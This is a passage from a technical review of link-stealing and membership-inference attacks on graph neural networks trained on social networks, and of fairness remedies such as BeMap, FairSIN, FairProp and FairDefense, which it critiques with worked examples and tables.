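This pattern is plausible in real networks, where a large group can be sparse overall but consist of small circles of friends who all know one another. According to the formula, the outputs for two friends have a correlation of 0.80 if each has four friends and two of those are mutual. The correlation drops to 0.10 if each has 40 friends and only two are mutual. Friendships in small, close-knit circles should therefore be the easiest to infer.

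The betweenness of an edge is the number of shortest paths that run through it, so ties that bridge separate parts of a network have high betweenness. The negative correlation means that samples with more such bridges were less exposed. In a segregated network, friendships across groups are often bridges and tend to link people with few mutual friends. The results for betweenness and similarity therefore suggest that these friendships are relatively safe, while the result for density suggests the opposite. Only a test on networks where members of both groups connect mostly within their own group could show which effect is stronger.

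### Testing the causal claim

To test whether density causes the exposure, Zhong and colleagues edited the graphs. They took 200 subgraphs and called each link group dense if its density exceeded that of the whole graph, and sparse otherwise. They called the attack on a group strong if it did better there than on the whole graph. They then added or removed edges until the group switched from sparse to dense or the reverse, and measured the attack again. The estimated effect is

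$$\text{ATE} = P(\text{strong attack} \mid \text{dense}) - P(\text{strong attack} \mid \text{sparse})$$

For the attack that also uses profiles, the estimates range from −0.32 to −0.48. An estimate of −0.40 means the attack is 40 percentage points less likely to be strong when the group is dense. The effects are smaller for similarity (0.20 to 0.34) and betweenness (−0.11 to −0.19), so Zhong and colleagues conclude that differences in density matter most.

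Splitting each variable in two discards the size of the changes. A group that moves from just below the overall density to just above it counts the same as one that becomes ten times as dense. A fall in accuracy from 0.71 to 0.69 can count as much as a fall from 0.90 to 0.60. An effect of −0.40 therefore doesn't show how many more friendships an attacker would discover.

A more serious problem is that adding edges can make friends' neighbourhoods less similar as well as making the group denser. Suppose two friends have four other friends each, two of them mutual. If each then gains four unrelated friends, the similarity of their neighbourhoods falls from 2/6 to 2/14. The new pairs of friends have no mutual friends. The attack may become weaker because of the higher density, the lower similarity or both. Zhong and colleagues also don't specify how they chose the edges or whether they retrained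 the GNN afterwards.

The experiment is good evidence that changing a group's edges changes its exposure, but it doesn't separate the effect of density from the effects of other properties that change with it. A cleaner test would rearrange friendships to change the number of mutual friends while keeping each person's number of friends the same. The distinction matters in practice because FairDefense, the defence Zhong and colleagues propose, works by making densities more equal.

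### Pairs within and across predicted classes

*Demystifying Uneven Vulnerability of Link Stealing Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory that compares pairs of nodes by the model's predictions instead of by social group. In this theory, the effect of one additional edge on the difference between two nodes' averages depends on whether the model predicts the same class for both nodes.

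In their model, features have means μ₀ and μ₁ in the two classes and the same spread σ. The expected difference in vulnerability between the two kinds of pair is

$$\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_0|}{\sigma}\,\Bigl|E[\delta_{\text{across}}]-E[\delta_{\text{within}}]\Bigr|$$

$$\delta_{\text{across}}=\frac{1+s_i}{(d_i+1)(d_i+2)}+\frac{1+s_j}{(d_j+1)(d_j+2)}$$

$$\delta_{\text{within}}=\frac{o_i}{(d_i+1)(d_i+2)}-\frac{o_j}{(d_j+1)(d_j+2)}$$

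Here *d* is the number of neighbours a node has before the new edge is added, with *s* of them in its own class and *o* in the other.

Suppose two people have ten friends each, eight from their own class. If they belong to different classes, becoming friends brings their expected averages closer by 18/132, or 14%, of the distance between the class means. If they belong to the same class, the expected gap doesn't change, because both averages move by the same amount. With 40 friends each and the same proportions, the change across classes is about 4%, so this theory also implies that a friendship leaves less evidence when the two people have many friends.

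The theorem establishes that same-class and cross-class pairs differ, and the proof suggests that cross-class pairs are more exposed under homophily. But the proof uses only expected values, so it leaves out the fact that two friends in the same class still become more alike as individuals, because each one's value enters the other's average. It also compares the same pair with and without an edge, whereas an attacker has to compare different pairs.

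Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on ten datasets. The table shows results on five of them for a graph convolutional network, with outputs compared by cosine distance. An AUC of 0.5 means random guessing.

| Dataset | Edges | AUC, same predicted class | AUC, different predicted classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | citations | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Proteins | molecular interactions | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| German Credit | similar accounts | 0.63 | 0.82 |
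| Credit Defaulter | similar spending and payments | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Ogbn-Arxiv | citations | 0.91 | 0.82 |

None of the ten datasets is a friendship network. In seven of them, pairs of nodes from different classes were more exposed than pairs from the same class. On Credit Defaulter, same-class pairs were more exposed by about 25 points, a gap that Zhang and colleagues highlight in their abstract.

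These scores assume that the attacker ranks pairs within classes and pairs across classes separately. A single similarity cut-off mainly suits pairs within classes, which are usually the majority. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who uses a single cut-off mistakes unconnected pairs across classes for links, so they set a stricter one for pairs across classes. On Proteins, with cosine distance, the stricter cut-off raised the share of correct decisions about pairs across classes from 63% to 98%, but the share for all pairs rose only from 51.1% to 51.4%.

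On Credit Defaulter, the share of cross-class pairs classified correctly rose from 66% to 92%, but this doesn't mean that more links were exposed. The AUC there is only 0.53, so the stricter cut-off probably just classified nearly all of these pairs as unconnected, which would be correct for most of them.

The theory is about predicted classes, not social groups, so it applies to friendships between Catholics and Protestants only to the extent that the model tends to predict different classes for the two groups. When it does, unequal predictions could make friendships across religions easier to infer.

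### Whether a person was in the training data

Membership inference attacks try to tell whether an individual node was in the training data, and a dense neighbourhood seems to increase the risk. In *Node-Level Membership Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, He, Wen and colleagues (2021) attacked three types of GNN trained on three citation graphs and a social network of users of the music service LastFM. On the citation graph Citeseer, one attack was right about 79% of the time. Nodes were more exposed when the graph around them was denser and when their features resembled those of their neighbours.

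He and colleagues explain that a node in a dense neighbourhood takes part in more aggregations during training, which increases its influence on the model. This is compatible with the results for links, because a person with many friends can have a large influence on the model while each friendship has only a small influence on that person's output.

However, the explanation is incomplete for GNNs that average neighbours' values. If everyone has 40 friends, each person enters 41 averages (their own and their friends') with a weight of 1/41, so their total weight is 1, the same as if everyone had four friends. A person gains influence by having more friends than their friends have. For example, someone with 40 friends who each have ten has a total weight of about 3.7. Density by itself increases a person's total weight in only one of the study's three GNNs, which adds up neighbours' values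 instead of averaging them.

The risk also depends on how the training graph was built. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (Khosla, 2026) compared two ways of sampling the training graph on Cora, PubMed (another citation graph) and Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia articles. Random sampling picks nodes independently, while snowball sampling starts from a few nodes and repeatedly adds some of their neighbours. Khosla measured leakage by membership advantage, the share of training nodes that the attacker correctly identifies minus the share of other nodes that the attacker mistakes for training nodes.

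Membership advantage was generally higher with snowball sampling than with random sampling, most clearly on PubMed. According to Khosla, this is likely because snowball samples concentrate on a few regions of the graph, so the model behaves more differently on nodes outside them. Density alone can't account for the risk. The snowball samples had more edges per node than the random ones on Cora and PubMed, but fewer on Chameleon, because Khosla limited the number of neighbours added from each node.

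The edges supplied when querying the model matter as well. For a GNN trained on half of Cora with snowball sampling, supplying all edges instead of none substantially changed the outputs of 36% of nodes. Khosla compared three conditions:

- With the original edges, which never connect training nodes to other nodes, membership advantage was usually highest.
- With all edges, it often fell sharply, especially for graph convolutional and graph attention networks, because training nodes and other nodes then influenced each other's outputs.
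- With no edges, it was lower than with the original edges, even where the gap between training and test accuracy was as large or larger.

The last result means that overfitting, commonly measured by this accuracy gap, is an incomplete guide to the risk. The second helps explain why He and colleagues got better results by querying a node's features alone than by including its neighbourhood, which mixed training nodes with others.

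Khosla gave the attacker the true membership of 10% to 80% of the nodes, so the results are more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a real attack would succeed.

Khosla doesn't compare social groups, but segregation may directly affect whose data is exposed when a study uses snowball sampling. Suppose 80% of ties stay within a group and a study starts from Catholics only. On average, 80% of their contacts are Catholic, as are 68% of the people two steps away and 61% of those three steps away. If half the population is Catholic, being Catholic is then evidence of having been in the training data, even before the attacker queries the model. Khosla makes a similar point about popular people, whom snowball sampling is more likely to reach. Changing the training algorithm cannot remove this kind of leakage, because it comes from how the data was collected.

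### Models that also read text

Newer systems use language models to turn people's posts or profiles into features for a GNN. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (He, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) tested 42 combinations of language model and GNN with six attacks, on ten datasets that include networks of Instagram and Reddit users. Attacks that infer links, training-set membership or a person's label generally worked better on these systems than on GNNs with simpler text features, such as word counts.

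On one citation graph examined more closely, the language model's features brought connected nodes closer together and moved unconnected ones further apart. The same features raised classification accuracy from 55% to 71%. This fits Zhang and colleagues' theory that models which separate classes better also reveal more about links.

The 2026 audit compares models rather than groups of people, so it doesn't show who faces the additional risk. People whose friends write about the same things might be more exposed than before, even if they have many friends. If so, results from networks such as Spammer, which have only a few profile features, may be a poor guide to these systems.

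### The same segregation with different risks

The claim that segregated groups have less privacy relies on segregation being a single cause and privacy a single outcome. The table compares two networks, each with two groups of 100 people. The second network is twice as dense both within and between groups, so the two networks are equally segregated.

| | Sparser network | Denser network |
|---|---|---|
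| Density within and between groups | 0.08 and 0.02 | 0.16 and 0.04 |
| Assortativity | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Average number of friends | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| Strength of the group signal, *dλ*² | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Correlation that a friendship adds to two people's averages | 0.18 | 0.10 |

In the denser network, an attacker can more easily infer people's religion from their connections, but less easily infer a particular friendship from the model's outputs. Membership inference might become easier or stay about the same, depending on whether the GNN adds or averages neighbors' features.

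The people most at risk also differ by attack. Song and Palanisamy found that attribute inference works best on people with many ties and on those whose friends share their attributes. Link inference should work best on friendships in small, close-knit circles, but the evidence on friendships across groups is mixed. Membership inference works best on people in dense neighbourhoods who resemble their neighbours, and it also depends on whom the data collection reached. A group can therefore be more exposed to one attack and less exposed to another.

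Segregation does increase the harm that exposing a friendship can cause. In either of these networks, learning that someone has a Catholic friend raises the probability that the person is Catholic from 50% to 80%. In a network where religion played no part in friendships, the probability would stay at 50%.

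## Changing edges or aggregation to reduce unfair predictions

If segregation makes a model's predictions unequal, weakening segregation's influence should make them more equal. Many remedies for unfair GNNs try to do this by removing edges, rebalancing neighbourhoods or changing how nodes aggregate information, so testing each remedy also tests whether segregation causes the inequality.

A smaller gap between groups doesn't by itself show that changing the edges or aggregation helped. Many methods also add a fairness penalty to training, a term that grows with the difference between the groups' average predictions. Others add an adversary, a second network trained to infer people's groups from the GNN's representations, and train the GNN to make this harder. Both can reduce a gap that edges didn't cause. A gap can also shrink because the model has become worse.

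Removing edges changes the mix of groups among a person's friends, but it also makes averages noisier because they cover fewer people. Suppose everyone has ten friends, eight of them from their own group. Evening out the mix requires dropping six of those eight. In the simple averaging model, a round of averaging multiplies the separation between groups by 4.5 with all ten friends and by only 0.2 after the cut. But dropping six friends at random would also lower the multiplier, to about 2.3. A convincing test therefore compares targeted removal with random removal of the same number of edges.

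### Dropping and rewiring same-group edges

FairDrop, Spinelli et al.'s method, randomly drops edges during training, removing same-group edges more often than others. When Lin et al. compared it with an ordinary graph convolutional network, the parity gap fell on two similarity graphs, from 8.5 to 6.8 points on Recidivism and from 17.9 to 14.2 on Credit Defaulter. On the two real social networks, the gap rose slightly, from 8.9 to 9.5 points on Pokec-z and from 4.0 to 5.4 on NBA, although these changes are smaller than the variation between runs. Accuracy rose by 6 points on Recidivism but fell by 7 on Credit Defaulter, 3 on Pokec-z and 1 on NBA.

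Rewiring replaces edges instead of only deleting them. *Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness* (2022), an early version, brings in nodes from elsewhere in the graph until a neighbourhood is exactly balanced. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (Wo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps every cross-group edge and redirects the same-group ones. If Ana and Ben are connected and both Catholic, the method looks for a Protestant whose features closely resemble Ben's and connects Ana to that person instead. On Pokec-n, where people have 16.5 neighbours on average, this raised the average number in the other region from 0.7 to 8.1. Of the 66,569 people, the number without any such neighbour fell from 46,134 to 8,183.

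Wo and colleagues report that rewiring does better than edge dropping. On Pokec-n, an ordinary graph convolutional network has a parity gap of 3.8 points and an accuracy of 68.6%. Edge dropping reduces the gap to 1.2 points with an accuracy of 67.2%, and rewiring reduces it to 0.7 points with an accuracy of 69.1%. But the rewiring figures match those for their complete method, which includes an adversary. The edge-dropping figures match those for NIFTY, an older method that also alters features and trains the model to give stable results. The comparison is therefore between two complete methods and doesn't isolate the effect of either edge change.

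Some researchers rewire graphs for accuracy rather than fairness, for example to relieve bottlenecks where information from many distant nodes must pass through a few edges. *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Graph Learning via Fairness-Constrained Rewiring* (Wang, Fesser and Weber, 2026) found that this reinforces existing bias and raises accuracy but reduces fairness. It proposes adding a fairness constraint to the rewiring. The finding supports the idea that edges affect fairness, because rewiring for accuracy involves no fairness penalty that could confound the result. However, higher accuracy can widen a parity gap by itself if the groups' true labels differ, as they do in the Sport network of basketball and baseball players.

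### Filtering selected edges

In August 2026, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, proposed weakening only those same-group edges that seem most likely to spread group information. Their method has three steps:

1. Mark a same-group edge if at least one end has many ties, or if the two people have a mutual friend.
2. In each message-passing step, drop a marked edge with a probability of 10% to 30%, and otherwise multiply its weight by 0.7 to 0.9. Leave other edges unchanged.
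3. Train the model with a parity penalty, which grows to full strength over the first 100 rounds.

This is a mild change. With a 20% chance of dropping and a factor of 0.8, a marked edge keeps 64% of its weight on average. Even if the method marked all eight same-group ties of someone with ten friends, their own group's share of the total weight would only fall from 80% to 72%. The selection also isn't very strict, because the cut-off for "many ties" lies between the 40th and 60th percentile, so roughly half of all people count as hubs.

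Lu and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, including Income, a similarity graph built from US census records with race as the sensitive attribute. They also tested versions with one part removed, and a control that filtered the same number of edges at random. The table gives parity gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset | Graph convolutional network | Filtering and penalty | Filtering only | Penalty only | Random filtering and penalty |
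|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 9.5 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| German Credit | 6.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Credit Defaulter | 3.5 | 1.5 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Income | 14.7 | 3.4 | 21.8 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Pokec-n | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The full method gave a smaller gap than the ordinary network on every dataset. Lu and colleagues attribute this to targeted filtering, but random filtering did as well or slightly better on four of the five datasets. On the three similarity graphs, the penalty alone gave smaller gaps than the full method. Targeted filtering did better than random filtering only on NBA, where results vary a lot between runs.

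The results on Pokec-n are harder to interpret. Filtering without the penalty gave the smallest gap, possibly because it weakened same-group edges. Testing this would require a version with neither filtering nor the penalty. The ordinary network is a poor substitute because it differs from the others in several parts of its design.

Accuracy rose from 63% to 72% on NBA, 65% to 71% on German Credit, 66% to 73% on Credit Defaulter, 64% to 75% on Income, and 85% to 91% on Pokec-n. The version without filtering came within 1.3 points of each result, so most of the improvement must come from the rest of the design.

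### Balancing each person's neighbours

BeMap, Lin et al.'s method, comes closer to testing structure alone because it uses an ordinary training loss. In every round of training, it samples each person's neighbours again so that the sample and the person together include equal numbers from both groups. A Catholic with eight Catholic and two Protestant friends would keep one Catholic friend and both Protestants, giving two people from each group. Everyone's expected average is then the same mixture of the two groups' feature means, even if those means differ.

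The method prefers neighbours who have a balanced mix of people around them. It gives each neighbour a score of

$$\frac{1}{|n_0-n_1|+1}$$

where *n*₀ and *n*₁ count the members of each group within two steps, and chooses neighbours in proportion to their scores. If all of a person's neighbours belong to that person's own group, balance is impossible, and BeMap keeps a quarter of them, or four if that is more.

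| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy with BeMap | Parity gap before | Parity gap with BeMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 70.6% | 68.9% | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| NBA | 72.2% | 65.4% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Recidivism | 85.9% | 77.7% | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| Credit Defaulter | 75.8% | 72.6% | 17.9 | 10.7 |

Pokec-z best supports the claim that segregation causes the gap, since the gap shrinks by more than 7 points while accuracy falls by less than 2. On NBA, accuracy falls by 7 points and the gap hardly changes. The gap also shrinks on Recidivism, which is puzzling if segregation is the cause, because that graph is hardly segregated by race. The smaller gap there may be a side effect of losing edges or accuracy.

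Even on Pokec-z, balance can't be the whole explanation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *FairSIN* that 42,783 of the 67,797 Pokec-z users (63%) have no neighbour from the other region. For these users, BeMap only removes neighbours, which makes averages noisier and groups harder to tell apart. Some information from the other group may still reach them through the second layer, since BeMap favours neighbours whose own neighbourhoods are mixed. When Lin et al. gave all neighbours the same chance of selection, the gap on Pokec-z was 5.0 points instead of 1.5.

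### Adding information from the other group

Yang and colleagues object that deleting edges also deletes useful information. They add information from the other group instead, in one of three ways.

The simplest version multiplies the weight of every cross-group edge by 1 + δ. On Pokec-n, the average person has 16.5 neighbours, of whom 0.7 are from the other region. Doubling the weights of cross-region edges raises their share of the person's total edge weight only from about 4% to 8%.

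The second version changes each person's features by adding δ times the average features of their neighbours from the other group. In the six-person network, Cleo has been in the current job for 6 years and Dan, Cleo's only Protestant friend, for 9. With δ = 1, both would have a value of 15. Ana has no Protestant friends, so the method trains a small neural network on people who have friends in the other group, then uses it to estimate the features such friends would have for Ana. In theory, this version multiplies the difference between the groups by 1 − δ, so the difference disappears at δ = 1 and reverses for larger values.

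The full version repeats the correction in every layer and adds an adversary. The table gives accuracy and then the parity gap in points, both from a graph convolutional network.

| Version | Recidivism | Pokec-n | Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.6%, 6.9 | 68.6%, 3.8 | 66.8%, 4.0 |
| Heavier cross-group edges | 85.6%, 6.6 | 68.2%, 2.6 | 65.7%, 3.5 |
| Features from the other group | 87.6%, 5.5 | 68.0%, 1.2 | 66.4%, 2.5 |
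| Adversary only | 87.3%, 5.9 | 68.4%, 2.5 | 65.9%, 2.0 |
| Full method | 87.7%, 4.6 | 69.3%, 0.6 | 67.8%, 1.5 |

The full method does best, but it also uses an adversary, so its results don't isolate the effect of changing the graph's structure. Changing only the edge weights reduced the gap by 0.3 to 1.2 points, but with GraphSAGE it raised the gap on Recidivism from 1.1 to 4.0. These results are weak evidence against the causal claim, because increasing the weight of cross-group edges can't affect the 69% of people in Pokec-n who have none.

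Changing the features worked better, without an adversary or a penalty. It reduced the group difference that message passing could amplify but left the edges as segregated as before. That fits the theory that amplification needs both segregated edges and features that differ between groups.

### Fair message passing

Other methods keep the edges and change the aggregation. The fair message passing algorithm of Jiang and colleagues starts from values *X*, which a small neural network computes from each person's features, and looks for new values *F* that minimise

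$$\frac{1}{2}\|F-X\|^2+\frac{\lambda_s}{2}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\left\|\frac{F_i}{\sqrt{d_i+1}}-\frac{F_j}{\sqrt{d_j+1}}\right\|^2+\lambda_f\sum_c\left|\bar p_{c}^{\,0}-\bar p_{c}^{\,1}\right|$$

The first term keeps the new values close to the original ones. The second gives connected people similar values, after adjusting for their numbers of ties *d*. The third is zero when both groups have the same average predictions, where *p̄* is a group's average predicted probability for class *c*. The settings λₛ and λ_f determine how much smoothness and equality count.

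Each layer goes through five steps:

1. Combine the neighbours' values with the person's original ones.
2. Apply the correction from the previous layer to get provisional values.
3. Measure the gap that remains between the groups' average predictions, and add a multiple of it to the correction.
4. Limit the size of the correction to λ_f.
5. Apply the new correction to the result of the first step, pushing the two groups' predictions towards each other.

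Jiang and colleagues stress that they use an ordinary training loss. But the third term is a parity penalty inside the model, so it counteracts unequal predictions whether they come from the edges, the features or the labels.

FairProp, which Kariotakis and Konar published in October 2026, replaces the penalty with a simpler correction. After each propagation step, it changes every person's values *h* to

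$$h_v^{\text{new}} = h_v + \bar h - \bar h_{\text{group}}$$

where *h̄* is the average over everyone and *h̄* with the subscript "group" is the average over the person's own group. All groups then have the same average.

In the six-person network, averaging over friends gave the Catholics 4, 4 and 5.25 years and the Protestants 6.75, 7 and 7. The group averages are 4.42 and 6.92, and the overall average is 5.67. FairProp therefore adds 1.25 to each Catholic's value and subtracts 1.25 from each Protestant's. The Catholics then have 5.25, 5.25 and 6.5, and the Protestants have 5.5, 5.75 and 5.75. A single cut-off no longer separates the groups, but two cut-offs would, because all three Protestants lie between the lower and higher Catholic values. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore still tell the groups apart, even though their averages are equal.

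Both methods build on APPNP, a GNN that repeatedly mixes neighbours' values with the original ones, so APPNP is a natural "before".

| Method | Dataset | Accuracy, APPNP | Accuracy, corrected | Parity gap, APPNP | Parity gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair message passing | Pokec-z | 66.9% | 70.5% | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Fair message passing | Pokec-n | 69.8% | 72.2% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Fair message passing | NBA | 63.8% | 73.3% | 26.5 | 18.9 |
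| FairProp | Pokec-z | 67.6% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| FairProp | Pokec-n | 67.7% | 67.3% | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| FairProp | Recidivism | 67.1% | 66.8% | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| FairProp | Credit Defaulter | 80.9% | 80.8% | 3.5 | 0.4 |

FairProp's results are more consistent, with little loss of accuracy on any dataset. Other researchers have had less success with fair message passing. Lin et al. measured its parity gap on NBA at 31.4 points, compared with 4.0 for a graph convolutional network. Kariotakis and Konar attribute such problems to its fairness term, which makes the results sensitive to the settings and does not guarantee that the steps lead to the best solution.

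FairProp is effective at reducing unequal predictions, but it is a poor test of whether segregation causes them. It removes most of the gap without changing how segregated the network is, and it also works on the Recidivism graph, which is barely segregated. The same correction would equalise group averages in a model without any edges. The methods that change only edges have smaller and less reliable effects, as one would expect if segregation is just one of several sources of unequal predictions.

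### Useful edges and hidden errors

Edges may contain information about the label as well as the group, so weakening them can reduce accuracy. The simplest way to remove their influence is to ignore them, so another method is worth using only if it works better than that.

Several methods don't clearly pass this test. On Recidivism, BeMap was about 10 points less accurate than the ordinary neural network that Qian and colleagues tested without edges, and its parity gap was a point larger. The two results come from different experiments, but the difference in accuracy is large. Jiang and colleagues found that fair message passing was about as accurate as the ordinary network on both Pokec samples. Its parity gaps were less than a point smaller, which is within the variation between runs. But on NBA, it was 8 points more accurate and its gap was 3 points smaller.

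A GNN can have high accuracy and satisfy parity but still produce many false positives. *FairGSE* (2025) warns that some fair GNNs reach parity this way, for example by rating poor credit risks as reliable. Suppose 70 of 100 people in each of two groups would repay a loan. A model that approves everyone is 70% accurate and has no parity or equal opportunity gap, but it also approves all 60 people who won't repay. *FairGSE* adjusts edge weights to avoid reaching parity through false positives.

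Reducing unfairness can also increase error when a model predicts numbers instead of classes. When Kariotakis and Konar used FairProp this way on German Credit, the difference between the groups' average predictions fell from 0.089 to zero, but the average error rose from 0.40 to 0.48. On the Pokec samples, the same correction barely changed the error.

### Methods that need to know people's groups

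All of these remedies use the sensitive attribute at some stage, which can be a serious obstacle. People may not disclose it, and US lenders, for example, are generally not allowed to ask applicants for their race or religion.

The methods differ in when they need to know each person's group. FairProp and fair message passing use it to calculate the correction, so they need it for predictions as well as for training. Lu and colleagues' method needs it only during training. The feature-based version of FairSIN needs it to train the small neural network, which can then estimate a correction from a new person's features alone. A company could also infer missing groups from friendships, but some remedies would then apply the wrong correction to anyone it misclassified.

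### When the minority is small

Balancing neighbourhoods may be impossible if one group is much smaller than the other. In the network of 80 majority and 20 minority members, an average majority member has 7.9 majority friends and 1.0 minority friend. Balancing this by deleting edges would mean dropping all the majority friends and averaging only with the one minority friend.

Lin et al. prove that BeMap draws people's values together around a shared centre if every balanced neighbourhood contains at least four people, including the person it belongs to. A majority member needs at least two minority friends to meet this condition. If friendships form at random with the network's densities, only 26% of majority members have that many, while 38% have exactly one and 36% have none.

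Adding edges leads to a different problem. Suppose everyone must have equally many friends from both groups, and majority members keep their average of 8.9 friends. They then need about 4.45 minority friends each, or 356 cross-group friendships in total. That gives each minority member 17.8 majority friends, so each also needs 17.8 minority friends, out of only 19 other minority members. Minority members would have about 36 friends, four times as many as majority members, and could be identified by their number of friends alone.

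Giving more weight to existing cross-group edges avoids adding new friendships, but it makes the averages over friends noisier. A typical majority member has only one minority friend, who would need almost nine times the normal weight to balance the other friends. That one person would then determine half of the average, and the variance of the average would be nearly three times as large as before.

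The proof of Lin et al. that the groups' averages coincide also works with uneven neighbourhoods, as long as everyone has the same proportions, such as 80% majority and 20% minority. A typical majority member could then keep the minority friend and three majority friends. But a typical minority member would have to drop every minority friend, because the average includes the person, who already makes up the 20% alongside four majority friends. Compared with an even split, where most of the loss falls on the majority, this puts much more of it on the minority.

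FairProp works for any group sizes because it doesn't depend on who a person's friends are, but it changes the minority's values more. With 80 majority and 20 minority members, the overall average is much closer to the majority's, so the correction moves each minority member's values four times as far as each majority member's. In a simplified example, Kariotakis and Konar found that correcting just once, after the last layer, reduces accuracy almost only for the minority. FairProp corrects after every step so that the network can smooth out the change.

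## Whether fairness and privacy can improve together

A bank that equalises its approvals across religions may still reveal its customers' friendships. Whether fairness and privacy conflict depends on which of three aims one has in mind:

- equal predictions, such as a small parity gap between Catholics and Protestants;
- low privacy risk overall, so that an attack does little better than guessing;
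- equal privacy risk, so that an attack works about as well on one group as on another.

Suppose an attack that infers friendships has a balanced accuracy of 0.75 among Catholics and 0.60 among Protestants. A defence that lowers these to 0.65 and 0.50 reduces everyone's risk but leaves the disparity at 0.15. Raising the Protestants' figure to 0.75 instead would remove the disparity, but by exposing more people. Either change could leave loan decisions the same.

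### Randomising friendships during training

Zhong and colleagues found link inference easier in sparse groups, so their defence, FairDefense, brings the densities of groups closer together. In each training round, it drops every real edge with probability *p*₁ and adds an edge between every unconnected pair with probability *p*₂:

$$p_1=\frac{u}{e^{\gamma}m+u},\qquad p_2=\frac{m}{e^{\gamma}m+u}$$

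Here *m* is the number of connected pairs in the network, *u* is the number of unconnected pairs and γ is a setting called the privacy parameter. On average the method adds as many edges as it drops. The next round starts again from the real network, so the changes don't pile up. The expected gap between the densities of two groups becomes

$$|E(d_i)-E(d_j)|=|d_i-d_j|\left(1-\frac{m+u}{e^{\gamma}m+u}\right)$$

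Under this formula, a larger γ leaves more of the gap, although the paper's text mistakenly states the opposite. As γ grows, the fraction approaches zero and the gap approaches its full size. At γ = 0, the fraction equals 1 and the gap disappears, but each round then uses a completely random network. The table shows the effect on the network with 80 majority and 20 minority members.

| γ | Real friendships dropped per round | Density, majority | Density, minority | Density, across groups | Share of gap left |
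|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 0% | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 100% |
| 4 | 16% | 0.098 | 0.180 | 0.057 | 82% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.092 | 0.128 | 0.074 | 36% |
| 0 | 91% | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0% |

FairDefense weakens segregation as a side effect. With γ = 2, the share of edges within groups falls from 82% to 73%, where random mixing would give 68%.

Making densities equal in a sparse network means leaving out many real friendships, because the gap shrinks in almost the same proportion as the number of real friendships kept. To halve the gaps in Spammer, where only one pair in 2,000 is connected, the method must leave out about half of the real friendships in each round and add as many false ones.

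In any single round, a given real friendship is *e*^γ times as likely to be present as a given false one (42% against 5.6% in the row for γ = 2). Training takes many rounds, so the real friendships can still be distinguishable from the false ones. Zhong and colleagues offer no formal privacy guarantee.

### Equal protection or a failed attack

On the Spammer dataset with a graph attention network, FairDefense reduced the privacy disparity from 0.139 to 0.038. This disparity is the average difference in balanced attack accuracy between pairs of link groups (links between men, links between women, and mixed links). The attack's overall accuracy fell from 0.687 to 0.490, and the model's accuracy fell from 0.681 to 0.563.

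The attack's accuracy of 0.490 on Spammer is no better than chance, and an attack that only guesses does equally badly on every group. The smaller disparity is therefore not evidence that the defence protects groups more evenly. The model is also close to guessing between its two classes, having lost about two-thirds of its margin over chance.

The Facebook results are more informative because the attack still works there. If a defence shrank the attack's margin over chance by the same proportion in every group, the disparity would shrink by that proportion too. With the graph attention network, the margin fell by 35% (from 0.234 to 0.151) and the disparity by 39% (from 0.083 to 0.051). With a graph convolutional network, the margin fell by 61% and the disparity by 57%. Weakening the attack by the same proportion for every group would account for nearly all of the drop in disparity.

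Zhong and colleagues reply that the attack becoming ineffective isn't the only reason the disparity shrinks. They tested the attack that also uses people's profiles, again on Spammer with a graph attention network. At settings that keep the model's accuracy around 65%, they report that the attack remains accurate while the disparity falls by about 35%. This shows that the attack hasn't failed completely, but it may still have weakened equally for every group. The attack's accuracy was 0.684 without a defence, and an equal weakening that lowered it to 0.62 would be enough to reduce the disparity by 35%.

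### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the standard formal definition of privacy in machine learning. It limits how much one record can change what an algorithm produces. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set of outputs *O*, an algorithm *M* must satisfy

$$P(M(D)\in O)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in O)+\delta$$

Small values of ε and δ mean strong protection, but what is protected depends on what counts as a record. DP-SGD, the usual method for neural networks, limits each training example's influence on the model's weights and adds noise to every update. Another method treats each entry in a person's friend list as the record and flips it between "friend" and "not friend" with probability 1/(1 + *e*^ε).

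Zhong and colleagues compared FairDefense with both and with a version that randomises the edges only once, before training. They chose settings that gave the models similar accuracy. The table shows results for the graph attention network and the attack without profiles.

| Defence | Spammer: model | Spammer: attack | Spammer: disparity | Facebook: model | Facebook: attack | Facebook: disparity |
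|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.687 | 0.139 | 0.812 | 0.734 | 0.083 |
| DP-SGD | 0.561 | 0.681 | 0.091 | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.074 |
| Flipped friend lists | 0.558 | 0.598 | 0.105 | 0.715 | 0.677 | 0.079 |
| Edges randomised once | 0.552 | 0.572 | 0.063 | 0.714 | 0.720 | 0.073 |
| FairDefense | 0.563 | 0.490 | 0.038 | 0.733 | 0.651 | 0.051 |

FairDefense has the lowest attack accuracy and the smallest disparity on both networks. DP-SGD hardly hinders the attack, because it adds noise to the model's weights and does not change the edges. Message passing still averages over real friends, so friends' outputs remain more alike than strangers'.

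Randomly flipping entries in friend lists hides edges but is poorly suited to sparse networks. A 1% chance of flipping each entry would give each user in the Spammer network about 100 false friends on top of five real ones. FairDefense avoids this by adding edges much less often than it drops them.

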